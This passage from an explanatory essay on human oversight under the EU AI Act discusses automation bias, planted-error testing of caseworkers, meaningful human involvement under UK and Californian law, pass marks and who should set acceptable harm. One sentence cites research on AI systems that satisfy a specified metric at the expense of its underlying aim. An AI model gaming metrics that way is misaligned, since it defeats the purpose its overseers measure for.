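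The rule also increases the share of correct matches that are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, and their errors are again independent, the pair will reject 19% of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). That may be acceptable for a stadium, because throwing out an innocent supporter is probably worse than missing a banned one.

The contents list of prEN 18229-3 has headings for the reviewers' independence, their competency and the technical prevention of unreviewed matches. If the system withholds every match until two people have recorded their verdicts, nobody can bypass that step, but both reviewers can still click "confirm" without looking. Article 14(5) does not require anyone to measure how often the reviewers are right.

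### Awareness of automation bias is not its absence

Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires providers to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier write that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law mentioned a cognitive bias. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, or any other cognitive bias, and its legislative history does not explain why it names only automation bias.

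Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. The benefits-software company could notify every caseworker by displaying a line such as "Remember that the system can be wrong". In the European hiring and lending experiment, professionals who received a warning of this kind followed the discriminatory AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that notification is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a provider has to assess whether its measures work, and automation bias could be evidence that they don't.

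The Act also divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. It puts the duty on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, although the bias appears in the deployer's office. The deployer controls workload, training, staffing and whether anyone answers for mistakes, all of which can affect how far people over-rely on a system, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that deployers share the duty for the causes they control, because "competence" and "training" in Article 26 should take their meaning from Article 14. No court has to accept that reading. Until one does, a deployer whose caseworkers approve everything in the last hour of a ten-hour shift can blame the screen, and the provider can blame the work schedule.

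Proving a breach would be hard even if everyone agreed on who was responsible, because showing a bias requires evidence from many decisions and a legal case usually concerns only one or a few. If Nadia accepted a wrongful refusal, she may have relied too much on the software, or she may have read the file carefully and misjudged it. Re-enacting the work as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the information that supervisors received and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps can help identify a reviewer who spends a second or two on each file, but are unlikely to identify one who keeps each file open and still defers to the software.

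The right answer may also be in dispute. In one of the paper's examples, a provider of hiring software promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The software then selects 30% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the promised threshold. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court applying EU non-discrimination law would probably give more weight to the context than to the ratio. Whether a supervisor who accepted the software's selection was biased towards the software depends on which standard applies.

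The focus on a single bias could also lead providers to overcorrect. A provider worried about a fine could make its software express doubt about every recommendation. Caseworkers would then accept fewer wrong recommendations but also reject more correct ones. Those false overrides would harm the office and the claimants, even though the provider had complied.

Article 14 does not apply if a provider concludes from its own assessment under Article 6(3) that a system in an Annex III field is not high-risk. One possible reason is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But the reviewer may defer to the system as much as someone overseeing a high-risk system would, so the exemption relies on human review being effective, which needs to be tested.

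### Spain's forced errors

A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) is one of the few official documents that recommend testing supervisors. It grew out of a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guide is not binding, and the agency plans to update it as the standards develop.

To help people stay aware of automation bias, the guide recommends a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that makes the system produce some wrong outputs on purpose, which are in effect planted errors. The deployer switches it on before the system goes live and again during training, and analyses how people respond. In one example, a system that grants aid to families proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. In another, an insulin system proposes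 an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to catch and correct it.

This provides the repeated decisions that a single court case lacks. It also divides the work sensibly, because the provider can build the function once for all its customers. Requiring the right amount as well as a rejection makes it harder to pass by objecting to everything.

The guide does not specify a number of errors, a pass mark or a limit on false overrides. It also confines the mode to test environments, because a forced error in live work could cause a real error. That is a sound precaution with real families' claims, but it means supervisors will usually know they are being tested. The Houston laboratory and airport operators avoid this problem by using invented cases, which never reach a real defendant or passenger.

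The documentation AESIA recommends is weaker than the test. Most of the 32 items on its list are manuals, requirement documents and governance plans. The item for forced errors is a manual describing the function. None of the items records how supervisors performed, so an office could complete the file even if its supervisors had never caught an error.

For high-risk uses, the guide also usually recommends that a person validate each action, however many there are, to prevent harm. But constant approvals can cause approval fatigue, so an office that follows this advice would need to check how its staff perform at full workload.

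### When does a person's involvement count?

Data protection law approaches supervision from another direction. An organisation that can show human involvement avoids the safeguards for automated decisions.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice interpreted it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use in loan decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the test is whether the score decisively determined the final decision, even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still have made an automated decision under the GDPR.

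Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must inform the person affected, let them make their case, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result.

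The Act does not define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explained the term in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers should actively check a system's recommendations, not apply them routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it alongside other relevant information. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

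California's privacy regulator has written a more closed definition. Its rules cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about such things as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A human counts as involved only if she meets three conditions:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, along with any other relevant information.
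- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If nobody meets all three, the business must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it was used and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

The rules do not cover public bodies such as a benefits office, so suppose Clara and Daniel review loan applications for a Californian bank. Daniel fails the second condition because he does not read the files. Clara reads every file, understands the output and can change the result, so she probably meets all three conditions. If so, the bank does not have to give her applicants the notice or the opt-out, even though she catches none of the software's errors. She would probably also count as meaningfully involved under the UK rules.

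Both tests can expose a token reviewer, as intended. California's is easier to check because an assessor can ask a reviewer to explain an output, look at which documents she opened and try to change a decision. The UK's open wording can cover pressures that California's list does not name, such as a manager who discourages overrides. Neither test depends on how many errors the reviewer catches, and both give an organisation a reason to describe its reviewers generously.

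### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What the organisation must show | Is the supervisor's performance tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | That people can oversee the system effectively | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | That two people separately confirmed each biometric match | No |
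| AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates as Article 14 | That supervisors have competence, training, authority and support | No |
| Commission's standardisation request | In force until 28 February 2027 | Nothing directly; it binds the drafters of standards | Verifiable criteria "where applicable", but none specific to oversight |
| prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German enquiry closed on 7 October | Judging by its headings: oversight measures, intervention functions and documentation | Has a subclause on testing for automation bias; no heading mentions a pass mark |
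| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft; went to ballot in November 2025 | Nothing; it is guidance | Not required |
| EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal in October | A quality management system | No; it concerns the provider's organisation |
| AESIA's guide (Spain) | Published, not binding | Nothing by law; it recommends manuals and governance documents | Recommended through forced errors, with no pass mark |
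| UK data protection law | In force | Meaningful human involvement, or else the safeguards for automated decisions | No |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 | A reviewer who meets the three conditions, or else notice, explanation and opt-out | No |

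## How could a benchmark become a requirement that an assessor can check?

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An assessor can work through a checklist or run an empirical test in which supervisors monitor the system and have to catch its errors. With their sample checklist, the assessor checks whether the supervisor has been made aware of her tendency to over-trust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button.

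Checklists are easy to use, but an assessor who relies on one can certify supervision that doesn't work. Clara, who is trained and has full authority but catches none of the software's errors, would satisfy all three items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "compliance theater" for a control that matches the policy on paper but doesn't reduce the risk.

Existing tools for assessors lean towards checklists. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) list ways to verify each of the Act's requirements, labelling each method either a "control", which checks processes and safeguards, or a "test", which measures how the system behaves. All seven entries for human oversight are controls, while the entries for robustness include several tests. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns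 Article 14 of the Act into questions, such as who is responsible for oversight and whether overseers have enough training to recognise the risks. A company could answer both questions without knowing how many of the system's errors its recruiters catch.

Empirical tests supply that number, but Langer, Lazar and Baum write that the tests require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, that the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that a reliable conclusion may take several studies. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the checklist's results are not clear enough.

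A checklist is a sensible first step because it can catch faults such as a broken override button before anyone recruits caseworkers for a test. But whether to run the test shouldn't depend on the checklist's result being unclear, because a clear result can be wrong, as Clara's was. A better rule would require a test whenever the provider or deployer relies on supervisors to prevent a serious harm. Otherwise, the checklist may be enough.

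The checklist can also contain measurements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator, such as the median review time compared with the time available, or the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches without help.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that Article 14 requires a person to be capable of overriding the system, but that a regulator can verify this capability no better than a client can. That is true if the regulator only reads documents, but planting errors tests part of the capability, because a supervisor either overrides the wrong recommendation or lets it through.

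Langer, Lazar and Baum add that without testable standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available. A standard prevents this if it requires the company to set an acceptance criterion before the test.

### Nine steps from a risk to a verdict

Here is how an office could get from a risk to a pass or a fail for its benefits software. The figures are invented.

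1. Risk scenario: The software misreads a payslip or loses a data transfer and refuses an eligible family, who go without the money until they win an appeal. Without supervision this happens in 50 of every 1,000 recommendations.
2. Risk reduction credited to the supervisor: The responsible authority has decided to accept at most 5 wrongful refusals in 1,000. The risk file, which records each risk and the measures against it, therefore relies on caseworkers to prevent 45 of the 50.
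3. Measure: The hit rate for wrongful refusals, counting only overrides that take effect before the payment is due, together with the false-override rate.
4. Pass mark: Preventing 45 of 50 takes a true hit rate of at least 90%. The authority also sets a maximum false-override rate of 5%, to limit the number of claims that the office pays by mistake.
5. Test method: Testers put verified claims from invented claimants into the caseworker's normal queue. She knows that the office does this but not which claims are invented.
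6. Sample: The test contains 60 wrongful refusals, each with a separate cause, and 1,140 correct recommendations, so errors are as common as in real work.
7. Acceptance criterion: The caseworker passes if she misses no more than 3 of the 60 wrongful refusals and wrongly overrides no more than 45 of the 1,140 correct recommendations.
8. Evidence file: The office keeps the records that an outsider would need to check the verdict.
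9. Trigger for retesting: The office repeats the test after a year, or sooner if the software, the screen or the workload changes.

The risk file has to state how much the supervisor is assumed to reduce the risk, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a required hit rate of 90% is too strict or too lenient. The pass mark is also easy to confuse with the acceptance criterion. The pass mark is how good the caseworker has to be, while the acceptance criterion is the result she needs in a particular test, and the two differ because luck affects every test.

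### How many misses to allow

A caseworker with a true hit rate of exactly 90% would miss six of 60 errors on average, yet the criterion allows only three misses. The reason is that a weaker caseworker could easily have a lucky run. If h is her true hit rate, and her chance of catching each error does not depend on the others, her chance of passing is:

P(pass) = the sum, for k = 0 to 3, of C(60, k) × (1 − h)ᵏ × h⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

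Here k is the number of misses, and C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 60. The table compares this plan with two others.

| True hit rate | Chance of passing: 60 errors, up to 3 misses | 60 errors, up to 6 misses | 120 errors, up to 6 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97% | over 99% | 99% |
| 95% | 65% | 97% | 61% |
| 90% | 14% | 61% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 3% | under 0.1% |

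A test can pass a caseworker who is below the mark (a false pass), which harms families, or fail one who is good enough (a false fail), which harms her and her employer. With three misses allowed, somebody who catches 90% of the errors passes only 14% of the time, but somebody who catches 95%, which is better than the authority requires, fails 35% of the time. Allowing six misses almost eliminates false fails but makes false passes much more likely. Doubling the test to 120 errors separates the best caseworkers from the borderline ones more clearly, but still fails many who catch 95%.

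The limit on false overrides works the same way. A caseworker who overrides 3% of correct recommendations would stay within it about 97% of the time, and one who overrides 5% would stay within it about 6% of the time.

Repeated attempts weaken the test. A caseworker who catches 90% of errors has a 26% chance of passing at least once in two attempts and a 36% chance in three. But a rule against any second attempt would be harsh. In an office of 20 caseworkers who each catch 98% of errors, there is a 48% chance that at least one fails by missing more than three. A reasonable compromise is to allow one retest with new files and keep both results in the evidence file.

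The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated. If a single failed transfer caused 20 wrongful refusals, they would add little more evidence than one refusal would.

### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any standard or draft.

> **Supervision of benefit recommendations (illustration)**
>
> a) If the risk file lists supervision as a safeguard against wrongful refusals, it shall state the share of wrongful refusals that supervisors have to prevent, the remaining risk, and who accepted it.
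>
> b) The deployer shall test each supervisor with 60 planted wrongful refusals, each with a separate cause, and 1,140 correct recommendations, under her normal working conditions.
>
> c) A supervisor passes if she misses no more than 3 wrongful refusals and wrongly overrides no more than 45 correct recommendations. An override counts only if it takes effect before the payment is due. A correct payment that she changes to a refusal counts as a miss.
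>
> d) The deployer shall record the test plan before the test begins and keep the results of every attempt.
>
> e) The deployer shall repeat the test every 12 months, and after any change to the software, screen or workload that could affect the results.
>
> f) If a supervisor fails, the deployer shall not rely on her review as a safeguard until she passes a test with new files. If three or more supervisors miss the same type of error, the deployer shall inform the provider, and the provider shall review the design.

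An assessor can check most of the clause against a dated record or a count. The words "that could affect the results" are the vaguest part, and a real standard would have to list the changes that matter. (The probabilities in the table apply to a caseworker who never turns a correct payment into a refusal, which the third paragraph counts as a miss.)

### Four places a pass mark could come from

No experiment can show how much risk is acceptable. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2025 seminar, likewise concludes that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgement.

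That judgement can take at least four forms, and the same supervisor may pass under one and fail under another. Of the software's 1,000 recommendations, 50 were wrongful refusals, and Nadia caught 30 of them. All 38 of her false overrides led the office to pay claims it should have refused.

| Pass mark | Nadia's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hit rate of 80% | 60% | Fail |
| Less harm than the software alone (500 units) | 238 units | Pass |
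| No more wrongful refusals than an experienced caseworker makes without the software (say 30 in 1,000) | 20 in 1,000 | Pass |
| No more than 5 wrongful refusals in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | Fail |

A fixed detection rate is the easiest to write down and to compare between offices, but it doesn't account for how often the software is wrong. If the software makes 50 wrongful refusals in 1,000 cases, a caseworker who catches 80% of them misses ten. If it makes five, the same caseworker misses one.

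Comparing the results of the supervised AI with those of the AI alone shows whether supervision is worth having. Requiring only that supervision improve the results is a weak requirement when the AI is bad, because a supervisor who cut the harm from 500 units to 490 would satisfy it.

Few people would object to requiring an AI system to do at least as well as the unaided expert it replaces. In *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) discuss a similar benchmark from an ISO technical report, which states that an AI system that automates a human activity should not perform worse than humans. They object that organisations often introduce AI because it already outperforms people, so the benchmark soon becomes trivial to meet. The report also does not specify whether performance means speed, accuracy or reliability. Where unaided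 experts make many mistakes, matching them may not protect anyone.

A limit on the remaining risk comes closest to the purpose of Article 14, and the hit rate it requires falls as the software improves. If an update cut wrongful refusals from 50 to 10 in 1,000, caseworkers would need to catch only half of them to keep the total at 5. A provider who doubts that people can catch 90% of errors therefore has a reason to improve the software instead. This approach depends on a good estimate of the software's error rate, and somebody has to defend the figure of 5 in public.

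An office could sensibly combine two of these, using the remaining risk to set the pass mark and requiring at least some improvement on the AI alone, so that a supervisor who makes things worse would fail. Fixed rates and expert performance are still useful for judging whether the mark is realistic. The people in the experiments described earlier mostly caught between 20% and 58% of errors, so reaching a mark of 90% would require either much better working conditions or errors that are much easier to see.

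Choosing a measure also involves values. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting thresholds all determine which errors matter and who bears the risk. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but Article 14 has no equivalent for oversight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the accuracy and robustness benchmarks.

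### Who should decide how much harm is acceptable?

The experts on a standards committee would normally set such a figure, but Laux and colleagues argue that standards bodies lack the political legitimacy to do so. In their view, legitimacy requires that the affected groups take part, that the process be open and accountable, and that the result serve everyone's interests. Technical committees tend to exclude the public, and industry has great influence in them.

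Laux and colleagues expect the standards bodies to avoid hard questions, as they have done before. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, began as a standard for certifying organisations. ISO published it as guidance instead after an advisory group warned that ISO had no authority to set social obligations that governments should define. A 52-member expert group advising the Commission on AI ethics worked for nine months without agreeing on a single non-negotiable limit. Laux and colleagues warn that if the AI Act's standards are equally vague, providers will set the thresholds themselves and still count as compliant.

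Their alternative is "ethical disclosure by default", in which a standard would fix the minimum tests, documents and public reports, and people with local knowledge and legitimacy would set the thresholds. For the benefits software, the standard would require running the test with planted errors and publishing the results. The benefits authority, courts, regulators and claimants' groups could then dispute whether 20 wrongful refusals in 1,000 is tolerable.

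Standards bodies have long made such choices, but that does not make the choices legitimate. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) notes that even technical safety standards contain value-laden thresholds of acceptable risk. The sampling plan contains one too, since allowing six misses instead of three shifts risk from caseworkers to families. The same paper warns that a court could find that the Commission had unlawfully delegated its power to private bodies. Legitimacy matters even more under the AI Act because, according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, harmonised standards and the CE mark had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights.

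Others would keep the decision in the standards committees but open them to more participants. *The European Telecommunication Standards Institute (ETSI)* summarises Cantero Gamito's argument that standards bodies need inclusive processes that balance technical and ethical concerns. Progress has been slow. Most experts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to civil society, including the time required, the opacity of the process and industry dominance. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) found that large enterprises still predominated, with big American technology and consulting companies often in the majority.

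Kilian and colleagues nevertheless want thresholds in standards, at least for some requirements. A standard that sets a result lets companies choose the cheapest way to reach it. Prescribing a method can stop them from using a better one. Their view deserves some caution, because Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems and Ebel works there.

Local decisions have drawbacks as well. The benefits office saves money when it tolerates more wrongful refusals, and a family cannot take its claim to another office. Two towns could also accept very different risks for the same benefit.

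The standard should probably fix the method, the minimum sample and the duty to publish, while a public authority sets the acceptable level of harm. For benefits, the responsible ministry could set that limit after hearing from claimants, and an office could adopt a stricter one. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that if the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" in their place, and a public body would then be accountable for the limit.

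### Who tests what

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure: those the provider builds into the system, and those the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. The testing can follow the same division.

The provider tests the design with people who resemble its customers' staff. It reports how many errors they catch and the test conditions, such as four minutes per file and a particular version of the screen. It can also supply its customers with a set of planted errors.

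The deployer tests its own staff under its own conditions, because an office that allows two minutes per file cannot rely on a result the provider obtained by allowing four. Since the high-risk requirements fall mainly on providers, a harmonised standard might not bind the office directly. But the provider could put the staff test in its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow.

Without repeating either test, the assessor can check that the plan was written before the results, recalculate the verdicts from the raw decisions, and look for failed attempts that the summary leaves out. She should also give a random sample of the test files to an independent caseworker. If that caseworker rightly disputes the answer key on three of 30 files, the key is too unreliable to support a limit of three misses in 60.

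An assessor needs more than ordinary logs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the Act's duty to keep records and still fail as evidence of effective oversight. The evidence file has to link each decision to the reference truth, to what the screen displayed, and to when any override took effect. Gaube and colleagues list tamper-proof logs and incident replay tools in their air traffic example. A replay would let the assessor see a file as the caseworker saw it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates.

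Most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess themselves, so the assessor will often be an employee, who should at least work outside the team that built the product. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) warns that notified bodies, which are outside assessors, may also lack independence from the providers they assess, and that little is known about their work because they often outsource it.

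### Objections to a mandatory test

People will prepare for a test once it has consequences. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* examines a similar problem, in which AI systems satisfy a specified metric at the expense of the aim behind it. Keeping the files secret and varying the errors helps, but the office should also compare the results with successful appeals. If caseworkers catch 57 of 60 planted errors while appeals keep exposing a different kind of mistake, the office should add errors of that kind to the test.

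A fixed method can also become outdated. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. That would keep the methods current, but companies would be less certain which method an assessor would accept.

Small organisations can reasonably complain about cost. The test in the model clause has 1,200 files, which would take each caseworker 80 hours at four minutes per file. For 20 caseworkers that is 1,600 hours a year, or nearly one full-time job, not counting the time needed to prepare the files. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations and estimated that a provider could spend thousands of euros just to find out which AI standards it has to follow. But vague rules also cost money, and Langer, Lazar and Baum expect the uncertainty they create to be worst for small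 businesses without a compliance department.

A small office could save most of the testing time by planting only the 60 wrongful refusals, five a month, which would take each caseworker four hours a year. A senior colleague would then recheck the caseworker's overrides on real claims to estimate her false-override rate without planting correct files. A full verdict would take a year, but the office could act as soon as the caseworker missed a fourth error. Several offices with the same software could share one stock of files.

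The office needs each caseworker's results from the secret tests, because a team average could conceal that one person's files go unchecked. If four caseworkers catch 98% of errors and the fifth catches none, the average is still 78%. Secret tests are a form of staff surveillance, though, and reporting individual results removes the protection an average would give. To limit the harm to staff, the office can restrict who sees the results, tell managers only who has passed, keep the scores out of decisions about pay, and agree these rules with staff before the first test.

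Another objection is that two laboratories could test the same arrangement and reach opposite verdicts. Some disagreement is unavoidable even if both run the test perfectly. If both test a caseworker who catches 95% of errors on 60 errors and allow up to three misses, they will disagree about 46% of the time. If she catches 98%, they will disagree about 6% of the time. Larger samples reduce disagreement most when the caseworker is clearly above or below the pass mark.

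Laboratories can reduce the rest of the disagreement by using the same files, instructions and scoring rules. Before a standard relies on this method, several laboratories should use it to test comparable groups of caseworkers on the same software and publish how much their results differ. If the results differ by much more than chance would produce, the method should not yet be used to decide whether a product can go on sale, though an office could still use it to improve its own supervision.

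### What should follow a failed test

According to *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Act gives no procedure for improving a system that fails a metric, and does not require standards bodies to provide one. A standard with a pass mark should therefore also state what happens when a system scores below it.

If one caseworker misses errors that her colleagues catch, the office can train her, reduce her workload or give her other work. It should also recheck the refusals she has approved since she last passed the test, because some of those families may still be without money. If most caseworkers miss the same errors, the provider has to examine the screen and the software.

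Suppose caseworkers catch 60% of wrongful refusals, leaving 20 in 1,000 uncaught, but the authority accepts at most 5. The provider could redesign the screen so that caseworkers catch 90%, or improve the software until it makes no more than 12 wrongful refusals in 1,000, of which caseworkers would miss about 5 if they still caught 60%. Either change requires repeating the whole test, not just the part that failed. A screen that makes caseworkers more suspicious may also lead them to overturn more correct recommendations, and if the software makes fewer errors, caseworkers may catch a smaller share of them.

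The office could instead use the software for fewer claims. If 40 of the 50 wrongful refusals come from claims with scanned payslips, it could send those claims straight to a caseworker, without a recommendation from the software. The software would then make 10 wrongful refusals, and if caseworkers still caught 60% of them, 4 would remain. Caseworkers will also make mistakes on the claims they decide alone, so the office has to count those mistakes before it concludes that the risk is low enough.

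If neither remedy works, the risk file should not count supervision as reducing the risk. The office may keep its caseworkers for other reasons, such as having somebody who can explain a decision to the family, but the file has to show 50 wrongful refusals in 1,000, as if nobody were checking. The office would then need another safeguard that brings the figure down to 5, or have to stop using the software to recommend refusals.
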